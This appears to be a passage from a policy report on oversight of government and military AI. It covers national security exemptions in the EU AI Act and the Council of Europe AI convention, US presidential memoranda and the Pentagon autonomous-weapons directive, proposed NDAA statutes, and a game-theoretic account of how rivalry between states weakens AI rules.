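| GAO | President, with Senate consent, after a congressional commission suggests names | Congress, by impeachment or by a joint resolution | Congress sets the budget |
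| Independent Reviewer | Home secretary | Home secretary | Home Office |
| Judicial commissioners | Prime minister, after the lord chancellor and senior judges jointly recommend a candidate | Both Houses of Parliament, except in cases such as bankruptcy or imprisonment | Home secretary, with Treasury approval of staff numbers |

Tenure seems to matter most when a watchdog investigates the person who can dismiss it. GAO's head serves a single 15-year term and answers to Congress, so Hegseth could shrink the test office but could not stop GAO from reporting on the results. Involving several institutions in appointments also helps, because a minister cannot simply pick an ally, but it can leave posts empty for years, as happened at the privacy board. None of the five bodies has a guaranteed budget, so even a judge who cannot be dismissed could be left without enough inspectors.

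The British arrangements have been tested less severely. No recent government has tried to dismantle either one, though a government with a secure majority could do so by statute. The Independent Reviewer has survived despite weak legal protection, which suggests that political custom provides much of the office's protection. The right to publish probably helps sustain that custom, since ministers would have to explain why a report that Parliament expects every year had suddenly stopped appearing.

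The government also has a reason beyond custom to keep the commissioners' posts filled. Without commissioners to approve them, ministers' new interception warrants could not stay in force for more than a few days. By contrast, when the privacy board loses its members, the surveillance it reviews continues. After *Slaughter*, an American body with a similar veto would probably have to be a court, because the president could dismiss executive officials who held it.

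## National security exemptions in AI law

A government that expects a new law to restrict its security agencies can ask for an exemption while legislators are still drafting the law. If it gets one, the agencies take on no new duties, and the government doesn't have to repeal a rule or disable an oversight body later. European governments obtained such exemptions in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act and in the first binding international treaty on AI, both completed in 2024. No earlier AI law had covered most of the exempted activities, so exempting them was not a rollback.

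### What the two exemptions cover

The EU's AI Act bans a few practices outright, such as building face-recognition databases by scraping photos from the internet, and sets detailed duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold, supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of entity is involved, so a private contractor working for an intelligence service is also exempt. The exemption also covers results from systems that are not on the EU market. An intelligence service could therefore buy face matches from a foreign company for intelligence work without bringing the company's software under the Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the EU left this wording unchanged when it amended the Act in July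 2026.

The Framework Convention on AI is a treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. Under Article 3(2), a party need not apply the convention to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". Another clause excludes national defence altogether. Ordinary police work stays covered unless national security is at stake, according to the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty, so Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) slightly overstates Article 3(2) in calling it a blanket exemption. Still, "related to" is much looser than "exclusively", the word used in the EU's AI Act.

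The convention does not bind anyone yet because it needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members. By late October 2026, it had 21 signatories, but only the EU, which is not a member, had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*.

### Who asked for them

The wording of the AI Act's national security exemption began as a response to *La Quadrature du Net*, the 2020 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice refused to exempt companies' data handling from EU law on national security grounds. *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Vogiatzoglou, 2024) describes how member states responded in 2021 by proposing to exempt private as well as public bodies from a planned privacy regulation. That regulation never became law, but the AI Act uses almost the same wording.

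Vogiatzoglou argues that the AI Act's exemption contradicts the Court's case law, which would make the exemption partly a rollback. No court has settled the question, and governments can respond that the Court was interpreting an older privacy directive and that legislators may decide the scope of a new law.

The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 excluded only military systems, but member states wanted a broader exclusion. According to minutes obtained for *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025), France's representative told a meeting of EU ambassadors on 18 November 2022 that the exclusion of security and defence must be maintained "at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria later supported France. A negotiator for the European Parliament told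 the journalists that this had been one of the toughest battles and that Parliament had lost it.

Parliament did better on the European Media Freedom Act. Seven governments, including France, Italy and Greece, wanted the act to allow spyware against journalists on national security grounds, according to Investigate Europe. The final 2024 text has no such explicit exemption. Journalists could publicise the threat to themselves, which may have helped.

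In the treaty talks, the United States wanted the treaty to cover national security. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell 2025), which draws on interviews with participants, reports that American officials expected the treaty to become a global standard and did not want repressive governments to join it while exempting their security services. The Commission could not agree because the member states had given it no mandate to negotiate on national security. The United States refused to accept binding rules for private companies. The final text leaves out national security and lets each country decide how to deal with companies.

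Negotiators had considered tighter wording. A December draft from the Council of Europe (2023) listed four versions of the exemption. Three covered only "essential" national security interests and applied only "if" the activity complied with international law, including human rights law. The final version dropped "essential" and replaced "if" with an "understanding" that states will comply. A state that broke human rights law would have lost the exemption for that activity under the stricter wording, but under the final version it can argue that the exemption still applies and that it has broken human rights law but not the convention.

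### One face-recognition system, two users

Suppose a company sells a police force a system that compares faces on live street cameras with a watchlist, and the country's intelligence service uses it too. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) discuss very similar examples.

| Activity | Does the AI Act apply? | Who must approve it |
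|---|---|---|
| The company sells the system to both | Yes, because one of the purposes is police work | No one approves each sale, but the company must meet the Act's requirements |
| Police look for a kidnapped child on live cameras | Yes | A judge or independent authority |
| The intelligence service uses the same cameras to gather intelligence | No | Whoever national law names, if anyone |
| The company sells a separate version only for intelligence work | No | Whoever national law names, if anyone |

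The police face the strictest rules. The Act bans them from using live face recognition in public places, with three exceptions: finding missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must first permit such use. The police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database and get a judge or other authority to approve each use. In an emergency they can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data and results.

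None of this applies to the intelligence service, even though it uses the same cameras and software on the same passers-by. If its officers later used the system to investigate an ordinary burglary, the Act would apply to that search. It is less clear whether the Act applies if the service finds a suspect for its own purposes and then gives the name to the police, who use the result without running the system themselves.

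In practice, the agency is the first to decide which purpose it is pursuing, and the Act does not require it to ask anyone whether the exemption applies. A regulator could disagree, the Commission could take the member state to court, and the Court of Justice would make the final decision, but each would first have to learn about the agency's use of the AI system.

Terrorism is the hardest purpose to classify. The Act allows police to use live face recognition under supervision to prevent an attack, while the Court of Justice gives terrorism as an example of a threat to national security. The Court distinguishes a serious threat that is present or foreseeable from the general risk of crime and disorder. But as Vogiatzoglou points out, a company cannot apply that distinction when it puts a product on the market, because it does not know what threats its customers will face.

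The European Commission's guidelines keep police work within the AI Act even when it aims to prevent threats to public security. This contradicts Maggiore and colleagues, who write that police with national security concerns could now freely use AI surveillance at political protests. But the guidelines are not binding, and some agencies do both police and national security work. France's domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, also investigates crimes, so whether the Act applies to its officers may depend on how they describe an operation.

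### Proven cases and feared ones

European governments have cited national security to keep algorithms used in welfare programs from outside scrutiny. *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (Prabu and Wisniak, 2026) describes two cases. In Spain, the campaign group Civio asked in 2018 for the source code of BOSCO, a program that decides who gets help with electricity bills. The government refused on national security grounds, and in 2025 the Supreme Court ordered it to provide access. In Serbia, the government gave the same reason for refusing to show the country's equality commissioner an algorithm used in social services.

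Neither government relied on the AI Act, which did not yet apply, and Serbia is not in the EU. But the cases show how far officials may stretch the term "national security". Paying an electricity subsidy has no obvious connection with the survival of the state, yet Civio took seven years to win its case.

The best-documented use that the exemption probably covers is in France. Since 2015, French law has allowed the intelligence services to run algorithms over large sets of communications metadata to look for signs of terrorism. Parliament later extended this to web addresses, and in 2024 it allowed an experiment in detecting foreign interference. These programs rest on published statutes, but the public knows little about how they work or how often they flag innocent people.

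Other examples reflect fears about what governments might do. French authorities used AI cameras to detect unusual behaviour in crowds at the 2024 Paris Olympics, and justified them as a public security measure. In 2025 Hungary banned Pride events and allowed police to identify participants with face recognition. Campaigners asked the Commission to act against Hungary for breaking the AI Act, but Hungary had not invoked the exemption when Prabu and Wisniak wrote. The two also worry about face-recognition software that Serbia bought from the Swedish company Griffeye, though without evidence that officials have cited national security to justify using it.

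Prabu and Wisniak, who campaign for tighter rules, give no example of a government invoking Article 2(3) itself. This is weak evidence that governments have held back from using the exemption, because an agency can rely on it without telling anyone. Regulators have not tested its limits either. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, no authority had announced any enforcement of the Act's bans a year after they took effect in February 2025.

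### Whether the exemptions are justified

The legal argument for the EU's exemption is strong. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Governments joined on those terms, which would be hard to reconcile with an EU regulator inspecting their spy agencies. The preamble to the AI Act adds that public international law is a more suitable framework for military AI, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*.

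This argument applies much less to the Council of Europe treaty. States join that treaty themselves and can accept any limits on their own agencies. The same organisation's European Convention on Human Rights already applies to national security, which is why the Law Lords could rule against detention at Belmarsh. A restriction on what the EU may regulate therefore ended up in a treaty open to countries outside Europe.

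Secrecy is a good reason to limit who can see information about an AI system, but not to exempt the system from checks on how often it picks out the wrong person. If an intelligence service had to register a face-recognition tool publicly, its targets could learn what the tool recognises and how to avoid it. The AI Act already deals with a similar problem for the police, who register sensitive systems in a part of the EU database that is closed to the public. Intelligence services may need even tighter restrictions, perhaps with access limited to one reviewer in their own country.

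Defenders also point out that other laws still apply. The Dutch lawyer Anton Ekker, a critic of how states use algorithms, told Maggiore and colleagues that the exemption would make little difference because national constitutions protect fundamental rights. EU data protection law also applies when an agency uses data that private companies or the police collected. For example, when France screens air passengers for suspicious travel patterns, EU rules bar the algorithm from explicitly considering protected characteristics such as religion.

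These laws leave large gaps. EU data protection law does not cover information that a state collects and analyses entirely by itself for national security. Human rights courts usually rule years after the surveillance, and only if someone discovers it and sues. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches the ethics of AI in Brussels, told the same journalists that oversight mostly begins after a violation. The AI Act requires checks beforehand, such as accuracy tests and human supervision, which human rights law rarely spells out.

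Market pressure may reduce the effect of the exemption. Intelligence services often lack the money and skills to build their own systems, and Vogiatzoglou doubts that companies will find it profitable to make a separate version just to avoid the Act. If she is right, many agencies will buy products that comply with it. Their software would be better tested, but the Act would not limit whom they watch, because its ban on live face recognition applies to use by law enforcement. The benefit will also be delayed, because the EU has postponed the duties for many high-risk systems, including those for law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), until 2 December 2027 (itcko, *EU AI Omnibus*).

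### Narrower ways to draft an exemption

One sensible limit, already in the AI Act, is to exempt purposes instead of agencies. If the Act exempted intelligence services, a government could free any activity from the rules by moving it to one of them. Under a purpose test, the activity stays covered whichever agency carries it out. But someone has to judge the purpose, and officials have an interest in describing it as national security.

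Legislators could attach conditions to national security exemptions. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) proposed letting states exempt only activities consistent with human rights law, a condition much like the one introduced by "if" in the 2023 draft. One of the draft's four versions also required the activity to be necessary to protect essential security interests. Conditions like these give judges a definite test, but judges can apply it only to activities they learn about.

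A duty to notify a reviewer with a security clearance would address that. It could be modelled on the AI Act's rules for police, who must report each use of live face recognition to the data protection authority and the regulator that enforces the Act, leaving out sensitive operational details. An intelligence service could tell the reviewer which system it was using, for what purpose and for how long. This need not make intelligence work impossible, since Britain's judicial commissioners already examine secret warrants before they take effect. The reviewer would need technical staff and the power to rule that a use was really police work. Each EU country would probably have to appoint its own reviewer because of Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union.

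The law could also require governments to disclose that they have used an exemption. Britain had to declare its derogation in 2001, so the Law Lords could test the Belmarsh detentions against the declared emergency. AI exemptions require no such declaration. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish annual totals for police use of live facial recognition, and American agencies publish the number of foreigners they target under Section 702, so totals can be published without exposing individual operations.

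Even a total could be revealing in a small country whose service used a system only once or twice a year. Publishing a range, or waiting a few years, would reduce that risk. The figures would show whether governments rely on Article 2(3) rarely or routinely, which outsiders currently cannot find out, but they would not prove that any particular use was justified.

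## US rules for military and intelligence AI, from executive memorandum to statute

In the United States, most rules on how the military and intelligence agencies may use AI have come from presidents and the Pentagon, who can change them without a vote in Congress. Between 2023 and 2026, two presidents wrote, revoked and replaced several of these rules, while an internal Pentagon directive from 2012 stayed in force.

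### Biden's order and memorandum

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order used the Korean War-era Defense Production Act to make companies tell the government when they trained very large AI models and what their safety tests found. It also led to rules on how civilian agencies use AI. Those rules left out military and intelligence systems, which the order assigned to a separate memorandum.

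Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on 24 October 2024. It directed agencies to adopt AI faster, but it also emphasised human rights, civil liberties and privacy, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The White House published the specific limits in an accompanying framework.

The framework banned agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or political views from biometric data alone. It also required agencies to keep a human involved in every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

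Other uses counted as "high-impact", and agencies could go ahead with them if they met certain conditions. Before using software to label people as suspected terrorists, for example, an agency had to weigh the likely benefits against the risks and test the system in realistic conditions. People who had not developed the system had to evaluate it, and the agency had to keep monitoring it once it was in use.

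An agency's chief AI officer could waive these conditions for up to a year at a time, and some of the bans covered only conduct that was already unlawful. The ACLU objected at the time that the framework left national security agencies to police themselves.

### Revocation and replacement

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, in an order that cancelled 78 of Biden's executive actions. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's AI order on the grounds that it hindered innovation. No attack or war prompted the decision, so it is weak evidence of how security shocks affect AI oversight.

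NSM-25 lasted more than 16 months longer, although Trump could have withdrawn it on the same day. One likely reason is that much of it promoted AI adoption, which his administration also wanted. On 5 June 2026 he replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

NSPM-11 blames previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and warns that competitors are developing military AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. National security pressure is part of the official justification, though it comes from rivals' steady progress rather than a sudden event. Even without that pressure, a change of president would probably have been enough to end NSM-25.

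| Subject | NSM-25 and its framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | A detailed list, including tracking people solely for exercising constitutional rights and removing humans from nuclear launch decisions | Censoring free speech, embedding ideological bias, and "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance |
| Risk assessments | Agencies had to assess every high-impact use | No specific duty to assess uses; agencies must test systems, and officials must write a governance policy within 90 days |
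| Civil liberties | Safeguards for particular uses, plus a general commitment to human rights, civil rights and privacy | Use must be consistent with civil liberties, the Constitution and laws protecting American citizens' privacy |
| Reporting | Agencies listed their high-impact uses every year for the White House | The governance policy must set reporting requirements |

The new surveillance ban adds little to existing law. Its effect depends on who decides what is lawful, as the secret legal opinion behind Stellar Wind showed.

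The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the memorandum as a way to give troops and intelligence officers the most advanced, secure and reliable systems while ensuring responsible use. On this reading, the Constitution and statutes already protect Americans, commanders remain accountable for obeying them, and more procedure only delays useful tools, some of which could protect civilians by making strikes more precise. Officials also had 120 days under the memorandum to write a strategy for managing AI risks and to propose standard testing methods.

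Some outsiders agreed. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had warned about the weakened privacy board, welcomed the plans to update military AI policies and hire more technical staff, according to Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*.

EPIC accuses the White House of paying "lip service" to rights because the memorandum gives agencies little information about how to protect them. EPIC also objects to the phrase "American citizens", since privacy and constitutional protections also cover many noncitizens. A presidential memorandum cannot remove those protections, but an agency that follows the wording closely might design safeguards only for citizens.

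The timing supports EPIC's criticism. NSPM-11 cancelled NSM-25 and its associated guidance immediately, but gave officials until 3 September to write a replacement. Even if the replacement were strict, the old framework would have been gone for up to three months.

The new policy could restore much of what was lost. NSPM-11 directs officials to keep it consistent, "to the extent appropriate," with the guidance for civilian agencies that Trump's budget office issued in April 2025. That guidance still requires impact assessments and human oversight for high-impact AI. But the phrase "to the extent appropriate" gives officials a lot of discretion, and some of the new rules will be in a classified annex. NSM-25 also had a classified annex, though its list of banned uses was public.

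*Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. Both sides could probably accept that description, since they mainly disagree about whether the caution was worth the delay.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense issued *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* in November 2012 and updated it in January 2023. The directive covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has chosen. With both kinds, the people in charge must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any use of force.

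Developers must design weapons to finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, and to stop or request instructions from an operator if they cannot. The armed services must test weapons in realistic conditions and train the people who use them.

Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review a weapon before formal development, and a similar group reviews it again before troops receive it. Some weapons are exempt, such as human-supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

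Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the directive's 2023 update, told reporters that the directive does not ban any weapon and does not cover early scientific research, according to Breaking Defense. He described the 2023 changes as "relatively minor".

This may explain why the directive has survived for 14 years, including Trump's first term, even though it is only an agency policy. It places little burden on the armed forces, who have their own reasons to want control over their weapons. In 2003, highly automated American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American jet over Iraq, killing three airmen. A rule against spying on protesters has no comparable support inside an intelligence agency, so it probably needs stronger legal protection to last as long.

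NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and then review it every year. Two weeks after the deadline, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still cited the 2023 version, and the Pentagon had published no revision by early December. The defence act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days, even if it does not publish the change.

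The delay has kept the old requirements in force but has not slowed the weapons programmes. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered preparations for a separate military command for autonomous warfare by October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Army plans to field autonomous combat vehicles and artillery by the 2028 budget year.

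Experts disagree about how much the directive needs to change. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for an update that clears up confusion about what "autonomous weapons" means. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls for a broader definition that includes the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. A program that recommends targets to an officer can shape an attack without counting as a weapon. A broader definition would put more software through senior review, but it could also give officials a reason to make that review quicker and less thorough.

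### The Senate committee's text

In June 2026, days after Trump signed NSPM-11, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill for the 2027 budget year that would write rules for autonomous weapons and military AI into statute. The vote was 18 to 9, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. The AI text largely follows a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, but the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

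Congress's earlier legislation on military AI had mostly set up procedures. According to LawAI, a research institute, the defence act for 2026 created a committee of senior Pentagon officials to write policy on advanced AI and required a standard way to assess the models the department uses. The 2027 text would add requirements for weapons.

According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would keep the directive's phrase about appropriate human judgment and add that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. The committee adopted substantial parts of Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*.

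To ensure human control, the bill would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene, and shut it down. Each system would need fail-safes that let people take manual control, and would have to record the data and logic it used to select targets. The Pentagon would have to keep the senior review that the directive now requires, and track failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in a central repository.

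The bill would also ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. NSM-25's framework had a similar rule, which NSPM-11 did not keep. Congress declared in the defence act for 2025 that AI should not weaken human control over nuclear weapons, but only as a statement of policy.

The committee supported military use of AI. In its bill, it largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons, proposes a command for them, and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI.

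The vote is evidence that legislators don't always loosen oversight in wartime. The United States was at war with Iran, yet Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees both chambers' defence bills as partly an effort to check the Pentagon's power. Lawmakers were frustrated by the war and by what some of them considered politically motivated dismissals of military leaders. Unlike in October 2001, most members had no reason to fear an imminent attack on their own country.

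On 14 July a motion to begin debate on the bill failed in the full Senate, winning 50 votes to 46 when it needed 60. Democrats voted against it, citing the war and the size of the budget, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Their votes also helped delay the AI rules, which members of their own party had written.

The House passed its own bill eight days later. It would also require the Pentagon to track AI incidents, which improves that provision's chances.

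Senior members from both chambers have since negotiated a combined bill. As of 4 December they had not released it, so it was unclear whether the AI rules had survived. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the bill could appear within days. The White House usually lobbies for final changes at this stage, and in 2025 it helped Nvidia get a restriction on AI chip exports removed from the defence bill.

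If the AI rules are dropped, their supporters can soon try again. Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee when Democrats take control in January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

### How much protection veto points give

Putting a rule into statute increases the number of institutions that must agree to remove it. A president can revoke a memorandum alone, while repealing a statute normally takes the House, the Senate and the president. If each institution agrees to a proposed repeal with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of removing the rule is p for a memorandum and p³ for a statute.

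| Chance that each institution agrees | Memorandum (n = 1) | Statute (n = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, in ordinary times | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| 0.95, after a security shock | 0.95 | 0.86 |

In ordinary times, the statute is about half as likely to be repealed as the memorandum. After a shock that frightens both chambers of Congress and the president, the gap in the likelihood of repeal falls from 36 percentage points to 9. The votes of October 2001 fit this pattern, since both chambers and the president agreed to loosen FISA within weeks of the September 11 attacks.

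The figures are invented, and real institutions do not decide independently. If one party controlled all three institutions and they always decided together, the chance of repealing the statute in ordinary times would rise from 0.34 to 0.70, the same as for the memorandum. Statutes are therefore harder to repeal under divided government. The Senate's 60-vote threshold also makes repeal harder, because it usually lets the minority party block it.

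The table covers only one attempt at repeal. With four independent attempts in ordinary times, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.81 for the statute (1 − (1 − 0.34)⁴) and above 0.99 for the memorandum. Rules in the defence bill are open to repeated attempts because Congress passes a new bill every year, and each one can weaken the rules in the last.

The same veto points also make it harder to pass a protective law. If each institution supports a new safeguard with probability 0.7, the chance of enacting it is again 0.34, whereas a willing president can issue an order at once. That helps explain why the first American limits on military AI came from the executive branch. An administration that wants lasting protections could issue an order first and then ask Congress to write it into law, but it would need to start earlier than Biden did. He signed NSM-25 less than two weeks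 before the 2024 election.

### What a statute would leave open

The bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has never had a clear definition. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn said that AI had cut some military decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she told members, according to Military Times. She doubted that someone supervising several systems could always spot a bad recommendation in time.

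The committee's text would help, because it requires systems to give operators adequate data and keep records that investigators could examine later. But Joseph Chapa, a scholar of military ethics and former officer, told the same hearing that it can be hard to reconstruct why a complex AI system recommended a particular target. An investigator could then know which target the software recommended and who approved it, but not whether the officer had a sound basis for agreeing.

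The nuclear ban is much clearer, though narrow. It would stop AI from deciding to launch, but not from helping to select targets. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI for nuclear targeting. A president with only minutes to decide might rely heavily on a plan that software had prepared.

Another gap is that the deputy defense secretary can waive the directive's senior review. This power has a reasonable purpose, since troops may urgently need a weapon that would save lives. Congress has tried to prevent abuse through the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, which requires the Pentagon to report any waiver to Congress within 30 days. Legislators can then ask questions, but the weapon may already be in use.

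The Pentagon can also neglect a duty that Congress has imposed. Federal law requires it to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which analyses how military operations harm civilians. In May 2026 the department's inspector general reported that the wider civilian-harm programme had lost staff or moved them to other work, that funding for its data platform had ended, and that its senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Congress had not required every part of that programme, so not all of these changes broke the law. But even a legally required centre can do little without staff or data, and its data would be needed to find out whether AI was contributing to strikes on civilians.

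Courts are unlikely to fill these gaps. A person injured abroad by an autonomous weapon would struggle to get an American court to hear the case, and no operator has an obvious right to sue over a missing fail-safe. Congress would mostly have to enforce the rules itself through hearings and budgets. Democrats have promised close oversight of the Pentagon from January 2027, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), although they may be less interested in oversight under a president of their own party.

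A statute requiring weapons developers to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI would lose much of its force if a later defense secretary rewrote those principles. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* avoids this by referring to the principles "as in effect on January 1, 2025". The Pentagon could still adopt new principles after giving the public 30 days' notice, but its weapons would also have to meet the old ones. The drawback is that Congress would need to pass another law to remove an outdated principle.

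## How rivalry between states weakens AI rules, and when security fears strengthen them

In 2025 the Republican senator Ted Cruz said that America would beat China in AI by out-innovating it and should not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and sums it up as "win first, tidy up later". A rivalry can put pressure on rules for decades, whereas the fear that follows an attack usually fades within a few years.

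### The race as a game

Suppose two rival states, A and B, each decide whether to keep or loosen their AI rules. A state that loosens alone gains a lead worth G, and the state that falls behind loses F. Loosening also causes harm, such as accidents and misuse, which lowers the loosening state's result by c and its rival's by s. If both loosen, neither gains a lead, and each loses c from its own loosening and s from its rival's. In the table, G and F are 3, c and s are 1, and each cell lists A's result before B's.

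| | B keeps its rules | B loosens |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its rules | 0, 0 | −4, 2 |
| A loosens | 2, −4 | −2, −2 |

A does better by loosening its rules, whatever B does. It gets 2 instead of 0 if B keeps its rules, and −2 instead of −4 if B loosens them. B faces the same choice, so both loosen and both end up worse off than if both had kept their rules. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

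With other numbers, if the rival keeps its rules, loosening is the best reply only when G is greater than c, and if the rival loosens, only when F is greater than c. The harm to the other country, s, affects neither comparison, so a government that cares only about its own people will ignore it. If the loss from falling behind is at least as large as the gain from getting ahead, there are three possibilities.

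| Size of the lead's value | Best reply | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| G and F are both greater than c | Loosen, whatever the rival does | Both loosen |
| G and F are both less than c | Keep the rules, whatever the rival does | Both keep them |
| F is greater than c, but G is less | Copy the rival | Depends on what each expects of the other |

Inspections could be enough to preserve the rules where each government wants to match what its rival does, because each would keep its own rules if it could see the other doing so. But in a prisoner's dilemma, a government gains by loosening its rules even when it is certain that its rival has not.

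This can change when states face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each state keeps its rules until the other loosens, then loosens for good. With the figures in the first table, a state that loosens first gains 2 once and then loses 2 in every later round. It therefore gains nothing overall by loosening first if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. But a government that expects one breakthrough to settle the contest will not worry about later rounds, so it will be more tempted to loosen even if that expectation is wrong.

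The game also treats all rules as a single choice. A real government can drop a rule that delays developers for months and keep one that takes them little effort, such as a duty to report test results.

### Whether the assumptions hold

Abiri argues that the case for loosening AI rules depends on three assumptions, all of which he rejects: that a lead will last, that rules slow developers down a lot, and that faster development makes a country safer overall. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in 13 months, so a country that loosened its rules would give up lasting protection for a brief advantage. He also argues that clear rules attract investment, and that deregulation would make it easier to spread disinformation and, later, to build biological weapons.

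Abiri's case is weakest on speed. He acknowledges that much of the research on whether regulation holds back innovation concerns environmental rules. That research may be a poor guide to software that improves every few months. A small gap between countries makes a lead less valuable, but it also means that a short delay could erase the lead.

The best argument for loosening American AI rules is based on the fact that they don't bind Chinese developers. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that American controls could help Chinese companies develop and sell competing models abroad. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* adds that licensing can protect established companies from newcomers, whereas standards developed through practice adapt as the technology changes.

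In July 2026 British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer planned to let anyone download it. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), it reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Even a short lead like this gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools. But defenders benefit only if developers restrict access to the strongest models in the meantime, so this is an argument for both staying ahead and keeping some controls.

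In 2023 China dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI but kept mandatory security assessments and strict content controls, so the claim that it will not keep any rules is also too simple. Abiri treats this change as a milder version of the American pattern, though he cautions that outsiders have to infer Beijing's motives from public statements.

### The retreat of 2025

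In 2023 the G7 group of wealthy democracies asked AI developers, in a voluntary code, to test for dangers such as AI systems helping with biological weapons. The G7's 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety". In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, Kraus (2025) treats this omission as part of a wider shift that year. Officials gave different reasons for different changes in that shift.

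| Change in 2025 | Main reasons officials gave |
|---|---|
| Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and dropped work on bias | Security: a focus on cyberattacks, weapons and crime |
| The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Growth: innovation, and resisting foreign rules that burden American companies |
| The G7 issued a statement on AI and prosperity | Growth: wider use of AI, especially by small businesses |
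| NATO adopted a plan to bring in new technology within 24 months | Security: winning the "technology adoption race" |
| The White House published its AI Action Plan | Both: "global dominance" in AI, and less red tape |

The pursuit of economic growth explains at least as much of the retreat from AI rules as security fears do. France had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, but by late 2023, a year before Donald Trump won his second term, it had joined Germany and Italy in resisting binding rules for them. In the meantime, investors had put 105 million euros into the French start-up Mistral, and one of its co-founders, a former minister, had warned that the cost of complying could kill the company.

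The timing also suggests that a sudden shock did not cause the rollback in the United States. Trump revoked Joe Biden's AI order a week before the Chinese company DeepSeek caused record losses in Nvidia's share price on 27 January 2025. One investor compared DeepSeek's new model to Sputnik. Kraus points to other motives, including a belief among some Republicans that "AI safety" was a cover for left-wing social policy.

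Companies also used security arguments for commercial ends. In 2025 submissions to the White House, OpenAI and Google argued that a patchwork of state AI laws could undermine American leadership or national security. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in May 2025, but the ban did not become law.

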